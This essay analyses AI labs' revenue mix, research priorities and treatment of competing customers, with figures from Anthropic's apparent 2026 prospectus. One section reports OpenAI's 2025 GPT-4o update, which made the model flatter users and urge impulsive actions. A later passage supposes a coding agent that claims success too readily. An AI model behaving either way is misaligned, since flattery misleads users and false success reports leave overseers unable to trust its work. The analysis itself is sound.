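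Anthropic is becoming less dependent on those five customers, but only because its revenue from other customers is growing faster. The Indian Express reports that customers outside the top five provided 64% of revenue in the first quarter and 79% in the third. Combined with the revenue in the table, those shares imply that quarterly revenue from the top five rose from about $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion, while revenue from all the others rose from about $3 billion to $13.4 billion. Anthropic hasn't named the five, so it's unclear whether any of them make coding tools that compete with Claude Code. That was plausible at least in 2025, when Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* reported that many code-generation products ran on Anthropic's models.

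### What "consumption-based" revenue includes

Anthropic divides its revenue into consumption, where customers pay for what they use, and subscriptions, where they pay a fixed fee. It expects consumption to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future". In 2025 consumption brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions $789 million, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the filing. Consumption made up about 83% of revenue that year and around 80% in the first half of 2026.

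It would be easy to conclude that Anthropic earns four-fifths of its money by selling model access to outside developers. But Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, describe the company's revenue as coming from subscriptions and from use of both its models and its Claude products. A customer can pay by use for Anthropic's own application just as it can for raw model access. Three customers show how this affects the accounts:

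| Customer | Whose application? | How it pays | Type of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A startup whose legal research tool sends requests to Claude | The startup's | By use | Consumption |
| A bank whose programmers work in Claude Code | Anthropic's | By use | Consumption |
| A freelancer with a monthly Claude plan | Anthropic's | Fixed fee | Subscription |

The bank and the freelancer both use first-party applications, but only the freelancer's payments count as subscription revenue. The bank's payments go into the same category as the startup's, even though the startup may be competing with Anthropic. The figures reported from the prospectus don't separate metered use of Claude Code and Cowork from sales to outside developers.

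Subscriptions therefore give only a rough minimum for Anthropic's product revenue. They earned about $3.3 billion in six months (a fifth of $16.29 billion), more than four times what they earned in all of 2025. Actual product revenue is higher because it also includes what customers like the bank spent.

Earlier leaks give a partial idea of how large that might be. In November 2025 The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* relayed internal projections, first reported by The Information, in which most revenue came from API sales and Claude Code would soon reach $1 billion a year. Anthropic took in about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or $8 billion at an annual rate, so Claude Code would have been roughly an eighth of the business. The projections are a poor guide to 2026, because they put revenue for the whole year at $15.2 billion, which Anthropic passed in the first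 six months. They also combined "API and related business applications" into one category, so the forecast, as reported, didn't separate API revenue from application revenue.

The product share has probably risen since then, because more of Anthropic's large customers now use its applications alongside its developer platform. But wide use doesn't always bring in much money. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Cowork spread faster than Claude Code had at the same stage. Yet Claude Enterprise users who don't code spend less than $75 a month on average. A company with 1,000 such users would pay under $900,000 a year for them, while each of Anthropic's 250 or so biggest customers spends $10 million or more.

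The consumption figure may become even less informative. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst expects subscriptions to disappear as Anthropic moves towards charging by use. If that happened, consumption could make up all of Anthropic's revenue even if the company sold only its own applications.

Outside developers who build agents with the Claude Platform are also buying part of the harness along with the model. The prospectus calls the platform an "agentic development environment" and says it offers customers the same building blocks that Anthropic uses for its own applications. Model revenue is therefore harder to separate from application revenue than it was in 2020, when OpenAI's customers sent text to an API and got text back.

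### Cloud sales and run rates

Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where businesses can buy software along with their computing, accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the cloud companies might give worse terms to "our models, platform, and applications". Its finished products can therefore reach customers through these companies too, so the 48% isn't a measure of API sales.

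These sales make it harder to compare Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's. When a customer buys $100 of Claude through a marketplace, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing expense. In 2025 that cut was about 16%, or $351 million on $2.16 billion of sales, by Reuters' calculation. OpenAI has told its investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflates revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that standard accounting rules require it to record the whole sale because it sets the prices and delivers the service.

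Subtracting the cut would have lowered Anthropic's 2025 revenue by only about 8%. But its marketplace sales reached about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, and if the cut stayed at 16%, it would have come to $1.25 billion. At that pace it would total about $2.5 billion for the year, so OpenAI's "billions" is fair. Anthropic's profit is the same under either method, because any cut not subtracted from revenue is later deducted as an expense.

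A bigger source of confusion is the run rate, which scales up revenue from a short recent period to a full year. Reuters Breakingviews, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of consumption sales by 13 and its monthly subscription income by 12, then adds the two (quoted in Willison, 2026). With $1 billion of consumption sales in 28 days and $250 million of monthly subscriptions, the run rate would be $16 billion, even if the company had earned only a fraction of that over the previous year.

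When a company grows this quickly, its run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, while its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. Comparing one lab's run rate with another's annual revenue could easily get the ranking wrong. A run rate is also less reliable here than for ordinary subscription software, because many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending by using Claude less.

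### OpenAI's subscriptions, business sales and advertising

OpenAI came to depend on its own product much earlier. It had opened the first commercial API of this kind, but within about two years of launching ChatGPT it was mainly a consumer subscription business. It told Bloomberg in late 2024 that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Silicon UK. Its total revenue that year was reportedly $3.7 billion. Anthropic was selling mostly to businesses at the time, and its chatbot had far less traffic.

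That statement is the best-sourced account of the split available, but it's two years old and gives no exact share. OpenAI doesn't publish audited accounts, so the current division between consumer subscriptions, business customers, API sales and advertising is uncertain. The business share has probably grown, because OpenAI has pushed into corporate accounts, Codex and services. Most reports of its total revenue are leaks or run rates. In November 2025, for example, The Decoder reported that OpenAI expected a run rate of $20 billion by the end of that year and break-even only around 2030. OpenAI's losses deepened in 2026 while Anthropic was making its small second-quarter profit, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

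Advertising is the newest source of money and the one that depends most on owning the product, because a lab that sells only an API has no screen to show ads on. OpenAI's advertising in ChatGPT reached a run rate of $1 billion by 31 August 2026, and by October ads were running in 89 countries. OpenAI says it keeps the ads separate from ChatGPT's answers.

Advertising appeals to OpenAI because only about 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users pay for a consumer subscription. Each free user uses computing time and used to bring in no direct revenue. Ad revenue of $1 billion a year is about $1.20 for each of the other 850 million or so, though many of them may not see ads yet. If the 50 million subscribers paid an average of only $10 a month, they would bring in $6 billion a year. Advertising was therefore still a small business for OpenAI in August 2026, but it has far more people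 left to reach than subscriptions do. Anthropic has no advertising, and Rijo found no sign in the prospectus that it plans any.

How a lab is paid also determines who benefits when its models become more efficient. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who pays by use keeps that saving, and Anthropic has to sell about two-thirds more tasks to earn the same revenue. On a fixed subscription, the customer's bill stays the same, so Anthropic benefits from any computing time saved. A lab paid by advertisers also keeps the saving, and it can earn more if people spend longer in the chat window. A lab can therefore have quite different reasons to encourage or limit use of the same model, depending on the product built around it.

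### Google and Meta can pay from other businesses

Anthropic told investors that substantially all its revenue comes from its AI tools. As TechCentral.ie points out in an AFP report, Anthropic has no large advertising business like Google's or Meta's to fall back on, and no cloud business like Microsoft's. OpenAI has no cloud business either, and its new ad sales are tiny compared with Google's.

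This changes what each company needs from an AI product. Google can count Gemini a success if it keeps customers paying for the office software that includes it. Meta can give away an assistant if it helps keep people in apps that show ads. Neither company has to recover the whole cost of a model from people who knowingly pay for AI, so it's hard to tell how much either earns from its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have to cover that cost with money from customers or investors.

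Google also earns money when Anthropic succeeds. It owns a stake in the company, rents it computing capacity and takes a cut when customers buy Claude through its cloud, while selling a competing model. Amazon is in a similar position. In one quarter of early 2026, it booked more income from its Anthropic investment than from its advertising business, according to Rijo. Much of Anthropic's revenue goes back to these companies as payment for computing. They can make money from AI even if their own models lose customers to Claude.

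Companies with other businesses still face pressure to earn money from AI. AFP reports that Google and Meta are also looking for new capital to pay for data centres. Their advertising profits give them more time than the independent labs have, but they will presumably want a return eventually.

### Labs are still selling models

OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models easier to buy, which they would have little reason to do if they were leaving the model business. For years, OpenAI sold access to its main models only directly or through Microsoft, but it has since extended sales to Amazon's and Google's clouds. OpenAI appears to want the customers who already buy their computing there badly enough to sell through both companies, even though Google is one of its closest competitors in AI and Amazon is one of the main backers of another.

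Anthropic says in its prospectus that it sells through the same clouds because their sales networks let it reach the market at a scale that would be hard for one company to match alone. In exchange, it pays a commission and lets competitors see its prices and terms. Its platform also reaches the many industries for which it has no product of its own. A lab can therefore sell an application for law or banking and still earn money from other industries by selling access to its models.

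OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be moving towards the same mix of revenue. OpenAI already had the consumer product and is adding business customers and cloud sales, while Anthropic already had the business customers and is adding applications. So far, product revenue has added to both labs' other revenue, which the commodity argument would predict only if the labs expected model margins to shrink later.

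### Revenue from recent models

AFP reported that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue "last quarter", without naming the months. It probably meant July to September, because the report appeared in late October and the prospectus already included customer numbers up to 30 September. In that case, these models brought in at least $13.6 billion of the quarter's $16.96 billion. But April to June is also possible, because the full accounts in the original prospectus stopped at the end of June.

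The figure shows how quickly customers change models, but not that four-fifths of revenue would disappear without new releases. Suppose a company spends $50,000 a month on Claude Code, and Anthropic replaces the model inside it in May. The whole $50,000 now counts as revenue from a new model, although the customer bought nothing different and might have stayed with the old one. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, the share of revenue from new models would fall to zero by definition, even if every customer kept spending the same amount.

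The actual effect would depend on competitors. Customers who pay by use could switch almost immediately if other labs kept releasing better models, but they would have nowhere better to go if every lab stopped at once. The 80% figure doesn't account for this difference.

Other evidence suggests that new releases matter a great deal. Anthropic says each new version of Claude has increased sales, and acknowledges that releasing more capable models is essential to attracting customers. By September 2026, existing customers were also spending about $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier, even after subtracting those who left. Better models probably explain much of the increase, since an agent that can work on a longer task uses more tokens. But wider use within each company would also raise spending, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

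The third-quarter slowdown could help show how much growth depends on the model. thezvi attributes the slowdown to weaker models and expects growth to pick up after the release of Opus 5.5 in September. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises another possibility, that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation. If growth stays slow even with a leading model, the limit is more likely to be how much work customers have for these products, which a newer model alone won't fix.

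## Has product competition changed what labs research?

Product competition has changed some of what labs work on, though the evidence is uneven. It could shift computing power and staff, change what labs train their models to do, or change what they publish. OpenAI has documented a case in which feedback from its product made a model worse. Some current and former OpenAI employees contradict its management on computing power, and outsiders can't check the figures. Company papers rarely deal with the risks of products in use, but neither do papers from universities, which don't sell chatbots.

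### Computing power and staff

The best evidence that products are crowding out other research would be a breakdown of a lab's computing use and headcount by purpose over several years. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what staff say, plus a few totals from Anthropic's accounts.

The complaint that labs put products ahead of safety goes back at least to May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. He had led its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He was in a position to know, but he had also been arguing with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and his posts gave no figures.

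In a memo to OpenAI staff on 1 December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google's Gemini 3 had recently beaten OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks. Altman told staff to delay work on advertising and AI agents. NDTV reports that OpenAI also asked some people working on shopping to help with ChatGPT, and that Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams.

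The work the memo reportedly delayed was mostly on other products, so it is not a clear case of products displacing research. The surge also included model research. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, told a conference that a big part of it was speeding up improvement in "focus areas within the models" (Fortune, 2025).

A stronger case appeared two months later in The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report drawing on ten current and former employees. OpenAI's researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before starting a project. Those who didn't work on language models were often refused or got too little computing power to test their ideas. One of them was Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to build models that keep learning without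 forgetting what they know, and OpenAI repeatedly turned down his requests for more computing power, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*.

Tworek's dispute was also partly scientific, because Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought the company's existing language-model architecture was more promising. A lab with no customers might have made the same choice, since it would also have had limited computing power to divide among ideas. At OpenAI it's hard to separate the scientific reasons for favoring language models from the commercial ones, because the language model is the main part of ChatGPT.

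Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the employees' account. He said long-term, foundational research still took most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects that went beyond any single product. Both sides could be right. For example, if OpenAI gave 60% of its computing power to research and put nine-tenths of that into language models, only 6% of the total would be left for all other research. It is also unclear from Chen's quoted reply whether he counts training the next ChatGPT model as foundational research.

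The clearest reallocation took computing power away from a product, OpenAI's short-video app Sora. In March 2026, six months after the app's launch, OpenAI announced that it would close it. Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding and enterprise products. Businesses provided about 40% of OpenAI's revenue that June, and the company expected half by the end of the year, according to The News International. *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) reports that Sora's researchers were to continue simulating the physical world for robotics. That work has little to do with anything OpenAI sells to corporate customers. The closure may not be permanent, since The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October that the company planned to bring Sora back.

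Some of the cuts affected research with a less obvious market. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese report on departures from OpenAI, lists AI for scientific research, video and hardware among the exploratory projects the company downgraded or closed. It also counts at least 11 senior departures between April and July, including the heads of safety systems and of the science project. Departures are weak evidence on their own. Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business and had pushed for these cuts, left because of her health, and three people who ran OpenAI's data-centre project joined Meta.

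Product growth hasn't left Anthropic short of money for research. The company spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. That was about 60% of its revenue and four times what it spent on serving customers. But company accounts normally count product engineering as research and development, along with training models that customers will soon be paying for, so we can't tell from the total whether safety research's share grew or shrank.

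Anthropic also moved staff away from products in August 2026, when it reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is a real loss to product development for a company racing OpenAI. The engineers made up just under 3% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff at the end of September, a headcount that thezvi takes from the prospectus, but presumably a larger share of its product engineers. Security is one of the safeguards in the frontier safety frameworks. Reliability and privacy also matter to safety, but corporate customers demand them too, so the products will have benefited from part of the move. Because the reassigned staff were engineers, the move is weak evidence about what Anthropic's researchers study.

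### How user feedback made GPT-4o flatter people

For training, good evidence would be a reward or release decision that depended on product data, followed by a change in the model's behaviour. OpenAI described both after releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

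OpenAI updates a model in ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

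An invented example shows how that can happen. Someone asks ChatGPT whether a weak business plan is any good. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up a share w of the total, the candid answer scores 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w, so the candid answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. Now suppose w starts at zero and three separate changes each add 15 percentage points to it. Any one change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 7.55 to 6.45, so each passes its test. All three together put the flattering answer ahead by 7.35 to 6.65.

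OpenAI then tested the combined model, and the results generally looked good both in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns. A model that has learned to earn users' approval will do well on those measures.

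Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance on a chatbot. The company chose the numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model because users in the test had liked it.

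The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI announced several changes afterwards:

- It would treat behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good.
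- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The episode is good evidence that product data can change a model's character. OpenAI had the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it ran the chat app, and it overrode its testers because of how users had responded. It's less clear that the product was the root cause, since people hired to rate answers can also prefer agreeable ones, and a lab that sold only model access could run into a similar problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't give the weights of the signals or compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, which would be needed to isolate that data's effect.

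The remedies kept user approval as a training signal. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon find tiresome, but it may not help with someone who comes back every day because the chatbot always agrees. OpenAI learned that ChatGPT had such devoted users when their protests made it bring back GPT-4o.

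OpenAI took on new safety work because of how people used ChatGPT. It admitted that deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus and said it would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. A lab that only sold API access might have been slower to notice how many people wanted such advice. But this work may have conflicted badly with the product. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's model policy research, later moved to Anthropic. The Hans India reported that, according to two people familiar with her exit, OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming emotionally attached to ChatGPT.

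### What labs publish

If products had changed what labs publish, labs' papers should differ from those of researchers with nothing to sell, and the gap should widen as the products grow. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, using 9,439 papers on generative AI written from January 2020 to March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

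Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' safety research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses and to harms from products already in use. Only 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) contained these words, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%). The percentages below are the study's counts divided by those totals, and a paper can appear in more than one row.

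| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Behaviour, including sycophancy, persuasion and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
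| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

The overall gap is small, and universities don't sell chatbots, so commercial incentives can't be the main reason so few papers cover these subjects. But universities have an excuse that companies don't, because the companies keep the records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues think companies have good reason to avoid publishing on harms that could bring lawsuits or regulation.

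The counts by topic fit a commercial explanation better than the total does. Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, and paying customers notice inaccurate answers. They published at about a third of the universities' rate on misinformation, which often harms people who aren't customers. But companies neglected behavioural topics such as persuasion and addiction no more than universities did, although a commercial motive for silence should be strongest there. The counts are so low that a handful of papers could change any of these comparisons.

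The count also omits evidence relevant to the conclusion. It leaves out system cards, the safety reports that labs publish with new models, where they often describe product tests. It includes research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but doesn't collect Meta's in the same way. The keyword search misses papers that describe a problem in other words. The count also excludes unpublished research. OpenAI, for example, had internal work on emotional reliance before the GPT-4o update. The data end in March 2025, so they also exclude that episode, ChatGPT's advertising and almost all of the period since Claude Code's launch.

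Strauss and colleagues also attribute the focus on models to concern about existential risk. Researchers who fear that a very capable AI could escape human control will study the model whether or not their employer sells anything. That concern shaped the field before ChatGPT existed and has influenced university centres as well as labs. Strauss and colleagues are critical of it and want companies to share usage data with outsiders, but readers can accept their explanation without sharing those views. Their study can't separate the effect of this concern on the companies' focus from the effect of sales.

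A drop in the total number of papers could be a clearer sign of competition. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a broad decline between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, which was changing from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini. They cite reporting that DeepMind may have held back papers for competitive reasons. Either product competition or competition between models would explain that, since a lab that sold only API access would have just as much reason to keep a better training method from its rivals.

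### Coding agents as research tools

Labs invest heavily in coding agents, probably in part because programmers pay well for them. But training and testing AI models also involves a great deal of programming, so a lab would want a good coding agent even if it couldn't sell one. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own codebase, and the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before, according to Anthropic's own figures, reported by Fortune (2026).

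Research itself has sped up much less. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 described its AI research as significantly faster with AI assistance but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two claims are compatible. If half of a 100-hour project is spent writing code, making coding eight times as fast cuts the total to about 56 hours, which makes the project about 1.8 times as fast. The real gain could well be smaller, because eight times as much code isn't necessarily eight times as much useful work.

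Anthropic plans to have its models help build their successors, which gives it a reason to improve Claude at coding that goes well beyond selling Claude Code. OpenAI has a similar goal. When Chen defended its research record, he described a long-term roadmap "towards an automated researcher".

Growth in spending on coding agents therefore can't show that products have diverted research. The same is partly true of moving Sora's computing power to coding. Advertising, shopping and plugins for contract review are better tests, because they do little to help a lab train its next model. OpenAI paused its advertising and shopping work during the code red but later rolled out ads in ChatGPT, so it evidently thought the revenue was worth some staff time.

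Using the same agent for customers and research is also risky. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some of those flaws could come from product training. If customers preferred a coding agent that claimed success too readily, and the lab trained on that preference, its researchers would get the same overconfident agent and might rely on it to check a safety experiment. This example is hypothetical, but the GPT-4o update went wrong in much the same way, because approval was treated as a measure of quality.

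For now, people direct the research. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it doesn't currently expect that it could safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. It hadn't found that any current model crossed its threshold for sharply accelerated progress, but said a future one might cross it soon. It also admitted that it hadn't always noticed promptly when its own model development sped up.

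## What happens to customers when their model supplier becomes a competitor?

Most customers keep buying a lab's models after it launches a product that competes with theirs. In the best-known cases where a lab cut off a customer or said it would, the customer was another lab or a company that another lab was buying. Other customers face less visible threats, such as the lab learning their business while working with them or selling its own product for less than they pay for tokens. They can often limit the damage by switching to another model, but US competition law offers them little protection.

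### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

Windsurf made a coding tool that ran on Claude. In 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude. Anthropic's chief science officer said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to Brookings, which draws on a report by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Brookings suspects another motive, because Anthropic was starting to sell Claude Code to the same developers and companies Windsurf was targeting. The planned sale probably mattered more, because Cursor competed with Claude Code just as directly and Anthropic kept supplying it.

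In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with OpenAI's models in coding, writing and safety, and Anthropic objected that this had helped OpenAI test GPT-5 before launch. Companies in most industries buy and study their competitors' products, but a lab that can run thousands of prompts through a rival's model learns in detail where its own model falls short.

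In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor to help train and test its own model. Anthropic was able to do this without cutting off Cursor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has admitted that the company is "not perfectly good" at keeping competitors from using Claude internally.

Brookings presents all three cases as Anthropic enforcing its ban on building competing products. The cases show that Anthropic will refuse to supply rival labs, but none shows it cutting off an independent company just because that company's application competes with its own.

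### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's terms would allow it to do that, however. The three labs' bans differ mainly in whether they cover applications as well as models:

| Lab | Key phrase, as quoted by Brookings | Rival model | Rival application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "to build a competing product or service" | Forbidden | Forbidden unless Anthropic approves |
| Google | "to develop models that compete with the Services" | Forbidden | Outside this ban |
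| OpenAI | "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | Forbidden if it uses OpenAI's output | Outside this ban |

A startup might sell a contract-review tool that sends each contract to a lab's model. OpenAI's and Google's bans don't affect the startup unless it also develops a model. But it may have been in breach of Anthropic's terms since January 2026, when Anthropic released its own contract-review plugin, even though the startup's product hadn't changed. Anthropic evidently tolerates many such customers, but they depend on its goodwill.

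If the startup then trains its own model on the answers it has bought, it could have a problem with all three labs. Training on its lawyers' own work would be safer. Even then, a narrow ban on competing models does not give a customer the right to keep buying, as Cursor found out.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor had been buying models from OpenAI for nearly four years before it made a deal with SpaceX. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to help Cursor train coding models and obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). If SpaceX did not buy Cursor, it would pay $10 billion for the collaboration. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August.

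Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's contract and give it no future models. It proposed 12 November as the shut-off date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It cites Twitter, which it says broke a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* says the violation was distillation. OpenAI also said that it was newly accountable for how people used Astra, its next model, and that the contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

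Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could still have reached those models in Cursor with their own API keys or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. That would have reduced the disruption for developers, but it also weakened OpenAI's case, because Cursor's servers assemble the prompt even when customers bring their own key. Some of OpenAI's output would probably still have passed through software that SpaceX owned.

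Consultants at IDC (2026) saw the decision as a competitive move that would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative harness for OpenAI's models. OpenAI also had a credible complaint about the new owner, and outsiders couldn't tell whether that or the commercial motive led it to leave.

OpenAI never shut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new cut-off date, and on 30 November SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that gives Grok Build the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company published those protections or the price.

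The new protections may have met OpenAI's concerns, but Musk still controlled SpaceX, so OpenAI must have decided a contract could deal with the problem after all. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX wanted OpenAI as a customer for its data centres.

Anthropic cut off Windsurf because a rival lab was about to buy it. But when SpaceX, the parent of a rival lab, bought Cursor, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. One possible reason is that Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity. A customer's access can therefore depend on dealings between its owner and its supplier that are unrelated to its own conduct.

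### Figma and the labs' assurances

Figma's complaint was more about trust than access to models. Weeks before launching Claude Design in April 2026, Anthropic asked Figma and Canva, which both make design software, to be partners, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap is starting to look a lot like Microsoft's*, which relays a report by The Information. Just before the launch, Anthropic added so many features that the product competed directly with theirs. Figma pulled out of the partnership, and Anthropic executive Mike Krieger left Figma's board.

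Dylan Field, Figma's chief executive, said Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications". Products often change late in development, so the added features don't prove that Anthropic misled its partners. But a partner that learns of them just before release has no time to prepare its own customers or products. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Investor.bg, reported that Sarah Sachs, head of AI at the software company Notion, heard Field speak and thought some companies had perhaps been too trusting. Founders and software executives told the newspaper that they had begun turning to cheaper models after Anthropic's launches.

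Customers also worry about the engineers labs send into their offices. An engineer who spends months automating a bank's work will learn how the bank operates, and the labs now sell products to banks. Semafor reports that the labs say they won't use this knowledge to compete with clients, but that they have a credibility problem because they trained on the internet's content without asking. A promise not to train on a client's documents doesn't cover what an engineer remembers, so the client has to rely on confidentiality clauses that are hard to police.

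At a venture-capital event in 2026, someone asked Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, why companies should trust it not to steal their business. He called the question fair but said that "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor" and that Anthropic was not trying to replace markets. Both companies did survive, but Claude Code overtook Cursor in revenue, and Cursor is no longer independent.

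Anthropic stated its position more formally on 26 October 2026, the day it filed its prospectus. It described itself as mainly a developer of foundation models, though one that might "from time to time" compete with application startups in "select categories", according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups* (2026). The statement seems to offer startups little hope, though Tech.eu saw some, because it doesn't name the categories or rule any out, and Anthropic already sells tools for coding, law, finance and design. Startups may take more comfort from the revenue Anthropic would lose by driving them away. Another part of the filing says that startups and technology companies make up a significant portion of its customers.

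### How a lab can squeeze a customer without cutting it off

A margin squeeze occurs when a company sells an ingredient to its competitors at a high price and the finished product to the public at a low price, so that competitors can still buy the ingredient but can't profit from using it.

In an invented example, a lab sells a coding subscription for $200 a month. A heavy user's monthly tokens cost the lab $150 to produce and would cost an outside developer $500 at API prices.

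| | Lab's own tool | Outside tool at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $200 | $200 |
| Tokens cost the seller | $150 | $500 |
| Left for everything else | $50 | −$300 |

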